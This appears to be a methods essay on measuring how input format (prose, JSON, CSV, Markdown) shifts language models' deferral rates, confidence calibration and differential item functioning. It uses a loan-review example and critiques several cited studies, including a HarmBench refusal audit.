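As in the test of overall deferral rates, counting repeated runs as independent overstates the certainty of a result, and ignoring the pairing usually understates it. The two errors don't necessarily cancel. *aiDIF*, a software package for comparing human and AI scoring, has a separate setting for responses scored both ways.

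A mixed model allows for both. For one record, it might be

$$\log\frac{P(\text{defer})}{1-P(\text{defer})} = \beta_0 + \beta_2 F + u_m + v_m F,$$

where $u_m$ is how much more or less model $m$ defers than average, and $v_m$ is how much its response to JSON differs from the average response. Leaving out $v_m$ would assume that all models respond to JSON alike, and the result would again be overconfident if only three of them responded.

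Clustered resampling serves the same purpose with fewer assumptions. It works like the paired bootstrap, but the researcher draws models instead of records, keeping all 20 runs of each model, because the record is fixed and the aim is to generalise to other models.

To find questionnaire items that models answer in one language but not the other, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* uses up to 45 matched pairs per item as the units, although these come from only nine models with five repeats each. When comparing Chinese with international developers, the study uses the nine models as the units. There are 84 ways to choose three models out of nine, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/84, or 0.012. After correction for testing 20 personality and attitude scores, at least five scores would have to reach that minimum for any to be significant.

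Zeinfeld and colleagues also pooled repeated runs. They ran six chatbots 20 times each on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam, and treated the 120 runs as "artificial students" to compare with people. To look for false positives, they replaced the chatbots with random samples of people 50 times and repeated the analysis. They concluded that the Mantel-Haenszel test was noisy, but by their published counts it flagged only about 3% of the items, which is within the 5% expected by chance from a test at the 5% level. The check also couldn't detect false positives caused by pooling repeated runs, because no person appeared more than once in a replacement group.

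Their Mantel-Haenszel test flagged all 20 items that their logistic regression flagged, but in the opposite direction every time. On one chemistry question, 92% of chatbot answers and 43% of student answers were right, yet the Mantel-Haenszel result shows a chatbot disadvantage. A reversed sign in the analysis is a more likely explanation than 20 real disagreements.

For a format study, a better check would use the same models throughout. The researcher could split each model's prose runs in half, label one half "JSON" and run the whole analysis. Any record the test flags would be a false positive.

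A lender with only one model can compare the deferral rates on each record directly between formats, and check whether the change is larger than the model's usual change. The lender doesn't need bands, because all runs of that model have the same underlying tendency to defer, and sorting them by rest score would only sort noise.

### Matching on deferral tendency or on accuracy

Ability is the obvious trait to match on in an exam, since a right answer on one question and a high total score both reflect it. For deferral, models could be matched on overall deferral tendency or on accuracy. Matching on deferral tendency tests whether equally cautious models defer more often on a record in JSON than in prose. Matching on accuracy tests whether models defer more often in JSON when they are equally likely to be right.

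The invented records below show how the answers can differ. In this example, deferral follows the earlier curve, with a slope of 10 and a threshold of 75%, and the format doesn't change deferral on the other records.

| What JSON does to the record | Accuracy in prose and JSON | Deferral in prose and JSON | DIF, matching on deferral tendency | DIF, matching on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes it harder, and deferral follows | 85%, 65% | 27%, 73% | Yes | No |
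| Makes it harder, but deferral stays the same | 85%, 65% | 27%, 27% | No | Yes |
| Raises deferral only | 85%, 85% | 27%, 73% | Yes | Yes |

A lender planning its staff needs to match on deferral tendency, because extra files take time whether or not the deferrals are justified. If the lender is worried about undetected errors, it needs to match on accuracy, because the record in the middle row is the dangerous one. The accuracy figure should come from a group of similar records in the same format. A model may get a single record right every time or wrong every time, so its accuracy on that record is weak evidence of its chance of being right on similar ones.

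#### The HarmBench audit

The choice of what to match on can change the result substantially. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) found this in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using HarmBench, a set of prompts meant to get models to produce harmful content. They used the results of 81 models on 398 prompts. A model passed a prompt if two AI judges both gave its reply the top safety score.

The main test for differential item functioning (DIF) compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. The researchers sorted the models into three bands by overall refusal ability, ran the Mantel-Haenszel test, and checked the results with logistic regression. They set a strict cut-off by simulating 5,000 sets of results without DIF and recording the largest effect on any prompt in each set. They also report a looser cut-off, which each prompt without DIF would exceed 5% of the time. They then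 repeated the tests with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text.

| Matching | Flags, strict cut-off (Mantel-Haenszel, logistic) | Flags, looser cut-off (Mantel-Haenszel, logistic) |
|---|---|---|
| One overall ability | 13, 17 | 94, 102 |
| Three separate abilities | 1, 2 | 50, 46 |

When each model has a single overall ability score, two models can score the same because one refuses more copyright requests and the other refuses more direct requests. They will then differ on many individual prompts even if nothing is unusual about those prompts. Using a separate ability score for each type of request removes this problem, and almost no flags remain under the strict cut-off.

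Some differences seem to remain at the looser cut-off. Chance alone would flag about 20 of the 398 prompts, but finer matching still leaves about 50 flagged. Stewart and colleagues point out that the separate abilities come from the same prompts they are testing, so these abilities can absorb real differences between developers.

Part of the fall may come from better estimates of ability. The simpler version of the paper's single-ability model gives each prompt only a difficulty, and the fuller version adds a sharpness. Because the simpler version is a special case of the fuller one, the fuller one should fit the training data at least as well. It fits worse, so the software can't have found its best fit. If the single-ability DIF test used the fuller version's estimates, as the paper's preference for that version suggests, it may have matched models whose abilities differ.

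The audit also shows that a large gap between groups does not by itself indicate DIF. Models available only through their developers passed 78% of prompts on average, and open-weight models passed 51%. After matching, no prompt met the strict cut-off for DIF in that comparison.

A deferral test that mixes loans, hotel bookings and online comments could have the same problem as the single HarmBench score. If JSON made models more cautious about loans and less cautious about bookings, total deferral might stay the same while many records showed DIF. With matching done within each type of record, most of those records would no longer be flagged for DIF, but a lender using JSON would still have more loans to review.

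### A shift shared by every record

Ordinary DIF tests can also miss the most harmful format effect, a rise in deferral on all records at once. This would happen, for example, if JSON multiplied the odds of deferral by 1.85 on every record.

| Model | Deferral in prose | Deferral in JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 65% |
| Bold | 35% | 50% |

If a researcher matches on the rest score within each format, the bold model in JSON is matched with the cautious model in prose, because both defer on 50% of records. They also have the same deferral rate on each record, so no record shows DIF. Comparing each model with itself shows that both defer 15 percentage points more often in JSON than in prose.

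If one group scores lower on every exam question, the group may be weaker or every question may be harder for it, and the scores alone don't show which. This ambiguity is hard to avoid with exams because the two groups usually consist of different people. A format test compares each model's results with its own results on prose. The researcher still can't tell whether JSON made the model more cautious or made all the records seem harder, but either way the lender has more files to review.

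The questionnaire study of nine models found a widespread shift between languages. All nine failed to give a valid answer more often in English (17.2% on average) than in Chinese (9.5%). Matching on the total number of non-answers within each language would hide much of this difference. The study instead compared each model's responses to the same item in the two languages, so its item results include the general shift. It states that these results are not conventional DIF.

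The invented record's odds ratio of 1.85 also includes any general shift, because each model was in the same band for both formats. The researcher can check whether the record is unusual by comparing it with the others. If the median record has an odds ratio of 1.5, this one exceeds it by a factor of only 1.23, or 0.49 on the delta scale, which is negligible. *aiDIF* offers a similar correction and warns that the correction assumes most items have no special effect. That assumption would fail if, for example, half the applications had several debts and JSON made all of those applications harder to read.

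#### Anchors in translated tests

Sometimes the same models haven't been tested in both formats, as when one company publishes results for prose and another for JSON. The researcher then needs anchor items, which are records that the format doesn't affect, to put the two sets of results on a common scale. If JSON raises deferral on the chosen anchors, the comparison will hide that rise, and records that JSON doesn't affect will appear to attract fewer deferrals in JSON. Choosing good anchors therefore requires knowing which records the format doesn't affect, but that is what the test is meant to find out.

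Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, faced this problem with translated tests. They gave 102 open models 250 maths problems in 11 languages and estimated the difficulty of each problem separately in each language. Each language's estimates had their own zero point, because lower scores in Telugu, for example, could mean that the models were weaker in Telugu overall or that every problem was harder in Telugu. Their anchors were the 63 problems whose difficulty rank varied least across the languages. They then tested the other 187 problems in each language against English.

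The share of tested problems with significant DIF ranged from 34% to 63% depending on the language and averaged 48%. Swahili and Telugu had the highest shares. The average change in difficulty was 1.14 on the log-odds scale, which would turn a 50% chance of a right answer into 24% or 76%. On a second set of questions covering general knowledge, the share ranged from 21% for Spanish to 69% for Swahili.

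These percentages overstate how common DIF is among all 250 problems because they exclude the anchors. Dhar and colleagues used the same results to choose the most stable quarter of the problems as anchors and to test the rest. They flagged 64 to 118 problems, or 26% to 47% of the full set. The true share could be higher, since some anchors may also have DIF.

Choosing anchors by rank may introduce another error. A problem that is easiest or hardest in every language has a very stable rank, but its difficulty is hard to estimate because nearly all models get it right or nearly all get it wrong. If many anchors are like this, the common zero point will be imprecise, and an error in it would shift all 187 tested problems in the same direction. Choosing the anchors with half the models and testing with the other half would remove the bias from reusing the data, but it wouldn't fix this imprecision.

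Dhar and colleagues tested the same models in every language, so they could also have compared each model's answers with its own English answers, without using anchors. That would have measured the full effect of translation on each problem, including any general loss of ability in the language. To identify which problems changed more than the rest, they would still have needed some assumption about the typical problem.

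The 34% to 63% range shows that a large share of items can shift even between versions intended to be equivalent. But translation changes far more than layout does, so the range is not a forecast for input formats.

### Small pools of related models

DIF tests come from a field with far more respondents. Maeda and Lu say that each group needs hundreds or even thousands of people per question, and their comparison of girls and boys had over 1,300 of each on average. About 6% of those questions had an absolute delta of at least 1. Questions like these go through a fairness review before pupils see them, so they should show less DIF than untested loan records.

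DIF can go undetected even in large samples of independent people. Cichrová and colleagues simulated groups of 100 to 10,000 people, and logistic regression missed 24% of the items with uniform DIF and 47% of those with non-uniform DIF, mostly in the smaller samples. The HarmBench comparison of developers had 32 models in three bands, or about 11 per band, so a single model could considerably change the result for a prompt.

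Models are also related to each other. Stewart and colleagues warn that models from one developer are not independent test-takers because they share training methods, which may have inflated the number of flags. Dhar and colleagues took their models from a public leaderboard of open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Many such models are modified versions of the same few originals, so 102 models may provide much less independent evidence than 102 people.

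This limits what a format study can show about models in general. Suppose the 15 models in the loan example come from five families, and JSON raises deferral on the record in all five. If each family were equally likely to show a rise or a fall, all five would change in the same direction one time in 16, so this result wouldn't be significant at the 5% level. Six families that all agreed would be enough if only one record were tested.

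Testing many records requires a stricter threshold, because a 5% test of 500 records would flag about 25 even if the format had no effect. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* warns that when only about 5% of items are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags may be false. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of records, which gives 0.01% for each. A record would then count as significant only if at least 15 independent families changed in the same direction.

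A lender that wants to know only about its own model can run it as often as it likes. Detecting a rise in deferral from 50% to 70% on one record, at the same strict cut-off, would take about 175 runs in each format, or 175,000 runs for all 500 records. The lender could use fewer runs by running every record a few times, picking the 20 with the largest changes and testing those again with new runs. The correction would then apply to 20 tests instead of 500. The second test needs new runs because some of the largest changes in the first round will have occurred only by chance.

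## What to do when a measurement depends on format

Suppose a model defers on 30% of loan applications in prose, 33% in JSON, 41% in CSV and 31% in a Markdown table, and repeated runs show that noise doesn't explain the gaps. A researcher has to decide which figures to publish, and a lender what to do about its CSV files. This section's table lists the main options.

| Option | What it gives | What it gives up |
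|---|---|---|
| Report one named format | An exact figure for users of that format | Any claim about other formats |
| Report the range over several formats | A measure of how far the figure can move | A single number for ranking models |
| Average over formats | A single number, or a steadier confidence score | A figure that applies to a particular format |
| Recalibrate or reset the threshold for each format | Confidence with the same meaning in every format | The cost of labeled records in each format |
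| Convert every input to one format | The same input whatever the original file type | Anything the chosen format can't express |

### One figure, a range or an average

A lender whose software sends JSON needs the JSON figure and has little use for the other three. A researcher who doesn't know which formats readers will use can report a range, which is 30% to 41% in the loan example. The researcher should also give the rate for each format, because adding formats can widen the range but never narrow it. *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a test of reasoning about tables, presents each table in seven serializations and also applies four changes to the table's structure, such as shuffling the rows or swapping rows and columns.

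The average deferral rate across formats is about 34%, so a lender with 10,000 applications a month would expect about 3,400 reviews. If it uses CSV, it will get 4,100. The average also depends on an arbitrary choice of formats, since adding a second version of CSV would probably raise it.

Averaging the confidence for each record is easier to justify. If a model's confidence in a decision is 0.95 in three formats and 0.55 in the fourth, the average is 0.85, which is an improvement if the model is usually overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested a similar idea on models that control robots. GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 rephrasings of each instruction, and averaging confidence over them lowered calibration error on all three sets of tasks. The error generally fell as the number of rephrasings rose. However, the study varied wording rather than format.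 Averaging could also make an underconfident model's calibration worse.

### Recalibrating for each format

*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026) used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, to recalibrate Llama-3.3-70B's stated confidence in its answers about tables. On 1,000 test questions, ECE fell from 0.315 to 0.029, but AUROC stayed at 0.518 because the curve keeps the answers in the same order when ranked by confidence.

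The model was right about 69% of the time, and its recalibrated Brier score of 0.216 is about what it would get by stating 69% for every answer. For deferral, this matters more than the improvement in ECE. A lender would send nearly every case to a loan officer with a deferral threshold of 75%, and almost none with a threshold of 65%. Voss raised AUROC to 0.619 by adding the table's size, its column types and the question's complexity to the calculation. A lender could similarly add the number of debts or missing fields.

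Each format may need its own curve and threshold, as each prompt did in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. Those prompts differed in their instructions, so keeping the old curve after a change from prose to CSV could do less harm. A lender can use labeled records to check whether the old curve still works. An accuracy of 75% measured on 200 records near the threshold has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

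Even with a correct calibration curve, the lender can pay more than it needs to. Suppose a model is right on 85% of applications in prose and 75% in CSV, and an error costs as much as five reviews, so the model should defer when its chance of being right is below 80%. After recalibration, the model decides the prose applications at an expected cost of 0.75 reviews each and defers the CSV applications at a cost of one review each. If the lender could convert the CSV rows into equivalent prose, those applications would also cost 0.75 reviews each.

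### Voting and routing

Zhang and colleagues tested whether converting uploaded files would fix the disagreements between them, using four document services and two of their datasets, MedQA and Construct. Their routing method converts every file to the format that had worked best for that service and task. They compared it with majority voting over three runs on the file in its original format.

Before either remedy, decisions differed between formats in about 44% of cases. Voting lowered this by a published average of 7.08 percentage points, and routing lowered it by an average of 44.21 points. The largest reduction from routing was 76.67 points, although the abstract gives 44.21% as the maximum. The voting average seems to contain a sign error, because it counts a reported 4.27-point worsening for Alibaba's service on MedQA as an improvement. Correcting the sign lowers the average to about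 6 points.

Routing removes nearly all the disagreement because it converts all four files into the same file. This would happen even if the chosen format led to wrong decisions. The reduction may also not account for noise between runs. For Alibaba's service on MedQA, about 25% of cases still counted as unstable after routing, yet decisions differed between the converted files in only 0.1%. Separate runs of the same file would normally differ more often than that.

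The accuracy results are better evidence that routing helps. Converting the Construct records from CSV to Markdown raised the accuracy of OpenAI's service by 28.74 points, with a 95% interval of 22 to 36. CSV was the service's worst format and Markdown was its best, so files that arrive as plain text would gain much less.

The voting result also helps show how much of the disagreement was noise, which the main experiment left open. In the earlier example of a service that departs from its usual decision on 5% of runs, majority voting would lower the share of cases with a disagreement from 18.5% to about 3%. Most of the actual disagreement remained after voting, so much of it probably came from the formats or the software that reads them. Some of the remainder could still be noise, because voting is less effective on borderline cases, where a service might depart from its usual decision on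 30% of runs.

#### Choosing the common format

The best format depends on the model and the data. Kim and colleagues found that average accuracy over five models was 81.2% with HTML, 81.0% with Markdown and 80.8% with CSV on their synthetic tables. LaTeX averaged 77.7%, partly because one model, Qwen3-235B, did much worse with it. On a set of real tables, LaTeX came second, just behind HTML. Kim and colleagues advise testing formats on the model that an organisation will use. *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025) describes FLEXTAF, a method that chooses a serialization for each task or combines several.

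A lender should choose the format on one set of labeled applications and measure the gain on another, because the format that scores best in a small test may have done so by chance. It should repeat the test after any update to the model or the service, since Zhang and colleagues warn that an update could change which format works best. The lender also has to check that converting applications to the chosen format loses no information.

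### Agreement between formats as confidence

Voss uses disagreements between formats as a measure of confidence. In Multi-Format Agreement, the model answers the same question about the same table in Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV. The most common answer becomes the final answer, and its share of the four replies becomes the confidence:

$$c = \frac{\text{number of formats that give the most common answer}}{4}.$$

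If a model reads 12 medals from three formats and 14 from the fourth, the final answer is 12 with a confidence of 75%.

Voss tested five models on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables. GPT-4o's agreement scores come from 500 questions and the other models' from 2,000. The table compares agreement with the models' stated confidence.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement | AUROC, stated | AUROC, agreement |
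|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.234 | 0.105 | 0.522 | 0.782 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.235 | 0.088 | 0.812 | 0.776 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.292 | 0.124 | 0.543 | 0.753 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.302 | 0.169 | 0.523 | 0.737 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.300 | 0.165 | 0.664 | 0.735 |

ECE fell by roughly 45–63%. AUROC rose for every model except Gemini, whose stated confidence already separated right from wrong answers well. Answers were right more than 85% of the time when all four formats agreed and less than 40% of the time when fewer than three did. Taking the most common answer also raised accuracy by 1 to 9 points.

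Most of the models remained overconfident. Llama's average agreement was 86.6% and its accuracy 69.6%, a gap of 17 points that accounts for all of its remaining ECE. A lender would still need to recalibrate the agreement score before comparing it with a deferral threshold.

#### Comparison with repeated sampling

A simpler method is to ask the same question several times in one format, with some randomness, and use the share of matching answers as the confidence score. Voss took five samples per question. On TableBench, a harder set of 836 questions, this method ranked answers better than format agreement did for all three models tested with both.

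| Model | ECE, formats | ECE, samples | AUROC, formats | AUROC, samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.295 | 0.223 | 0.776 | 0.854 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.132 | 0.105 | 0.794 | 0.814 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.371 | 0.323 | 0.776 | 0.828 |

The difference for Gemini is small enough to be chance. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.852 with format agreement, but Voss had no budget left to run repeated sampling on it. The prompts also differed, because the sampling prompt left out the request for a confidence figure. Llama was right on 42.5% of questions with sampling and 34.3% with format agreement, so the prompt may have affected accuracy as well as the ranking.

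For Llama on WikiTableQuestions, the AUROC of format agreement could be 4 points lower than that of sampling, since the 95% interval for the difference (format agreement minus sampling) runs from −0.042 to 0.019. Voss describes the two methods as statistically equivalent because a test found no significant difference, but that result doesn't rule out a deficit of this size. The main advantage of format agreement is that it takes four model calls instead of five, though the saving in tokens may differ because HTML makes the prompt longer.

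Combining the two methods raised Llama's AUROC on held-out questions to 0.807, from 0.728 for formats alone and 0.742 for samples alone. Voss concludes that the two methods detect different errors. But the combination uses nine calls, so a comparison with nine samples in one format would show how much of the gain comes from the extra calls.

#### Agreeing and being wrong

A model can give the same wrong answer in every format, for example if it always adds up the wrong column. On WikiTableQuestions, DeepSeek-V3 gave the same answer in all four formats for 60.7% of questions. If 85% of those answers were right, the wrong ones would make up about 9% of all questions and a third of the model's errors. Because all four formats agreed, each of these errors would have a confidence of 100%, and no deferral threshold would send them to a person. On TableBench, GPT-4o-mini was right on only 27% of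 questions, but its ECE of 0.371 suggests that its average agreement was about 64%.

The risk is greater for loan decisions because there are only two possible answers, so two wrong decisions on the same case always match, while two wrong numbers rarely match by accident. A model that tossed a coin in each format would give the same decision in all four formats one time in eight, and its average agreement would be 69%. The score can take only three values, 50%, 75% and 100%, so a lender can't use it to tell cases at 80% from cases at 95%.

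### Disagreement as a defect or as a warning

Disagreement is a defect if one format is worse than the others. Suppose the software cuts off long CSV files and the model has to guess. The CSV decision will then differ from the rest on about half the applications, whether they are easy or hard. These disagreements lower confidence without identifying the cases the model would get wrong from a complete file. The lender should repair the software or convert the files. Disagreement is also a defect for applicants, since two people with the same finances could get different decisions because their files were in different formats.

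Disagreement among a model's answers is a useful warning if the versions of the input are equivalent, the model reads them about equally well, and its errors differ between formats. The last condition matters a lot. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of four formats. If its errors are unrelated, a unanimous yes-or-no decision is right 99.6% of the time, because all four decisions are right 41% of the time and all four are wrong 0.16% of the time. If the same records cause errors in every format, every decision is unanimous and 20% are wrong. On WikiTableQuestions, the accuracy of unanimous answers lies between these extremes.

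Voss treats a changed answer as evidence that the model relies on the surface of the text. But the model may already have been undecided, so that even a small change to the input changed its answer. Either explanation makes the answer less trustworthy, but only the first implies that the layout is the problem. Testing the first explanation would require a control with minor spacing changes in one format.

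A lender could combine the two views. It could convert its files to the format in which the model performs best, run borderline applications in other formats in which the model performs nearly as well, and defer any application on which the decisions differ. It could then test on labeled cases whether this finds more errors than running the best format the same number of times.

### Training on varied formats

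Training could reduce the dependence on format. In *Latent Bridges for Multi-Table Question Answering*, GRAB, the system with a separate channel for table structure, scored 45.73% on one dataset in CSV after training on another format, and 85.53% after training on CSV. The gains on three other datasets were only 2 to 3 points. Each version was trained on only one format, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on a mixture would give good results in all of them.

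In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, using a mixture of prompt templates for each, and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task. For the smallest Llama model, the score with the worst template rose from 0.210 to 0.363, on a scale where 1 means that the answer matches the reference text. For the larger Llama model, however, several of the methods lowered the worst score. Even after training, the gap between the best and worst templates was 40% to 57% of performance.

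They also tested a method that directly penalises differences between a model's outputs under two prompts. It rarely did better than varying the templates. For both Llama models, it produced the most consistent outputs on the kinds of task used in training, but not on new tasks. The templates changed the wording and structure of the prompts but not the serialization of tables, and the study didn't measure calibration or deferral. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju didn't vary serialization either. The Qwen model they trained to weigh costs was given records written in only one way.

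Successful training would also make format agreement less useful for detecting errors, because a model that gave the same answer in every format would agree with itself even when it was wrong. DeepSeek-V3's results fit this pattern. It gave the same answer in all four formats on 60.7% of questions in WikiTableQuestions, where AUROC was about 0.75, but on only 28.9% in TableBench, where AUROC was 0.852. The two sets of questions also differ in other ways. Training should therefore aim to raise accuracy in the worst format, and researchers should measure consistency separately.

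### What to report

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* ends with a checklist for studies of confidence. It covers the full prompt, how researchers combine token probabilities, the rule for marking answers, the ECE bins, a ranking score such as AUROC, and intervals for any comparison. The table extends the checklist to a deferral test on records.

| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, test dates and settings |
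| Records | One complete record in every format, and the conversion program, including its treatment of missing values |
| Delivery | Text in the prompt or an uploaded file, and the position of the instruction |
| Choices | The exact options, any stated costs, and the person or system that receives deferred cases |
| Counting | The rule for a deferral, and the share of unreadable replies in each format |
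| Confidence | Stated or token confidence, and the full text before the answer |
| Results | Accuracy, deferral rate, ECE and AUROC for each format |
| Noise | The number of records and runs, and the noise floor for each format |
| Adjustments | Any calibration curve, threshold or choice of format, and the records used to set it |

Researchers should also publish the decision, confidence and correct answer for every record, run and format. Other researchers could then count the flips, apply a different margin or test for differential item functioning. For the 500 invented applications tested earlier, a short summary could read:

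> The model deferred on 30% of applications in prose and 33% in JSON, a difference of 3 points (90% interval −0.2 to 6.2). This doesn't establish equivalence within the 5-point margin we set before the test. Decisions differed between formats on 19% of applications, and between repeated runs in the same format on 12%. We did not test CSV or uploaded files.
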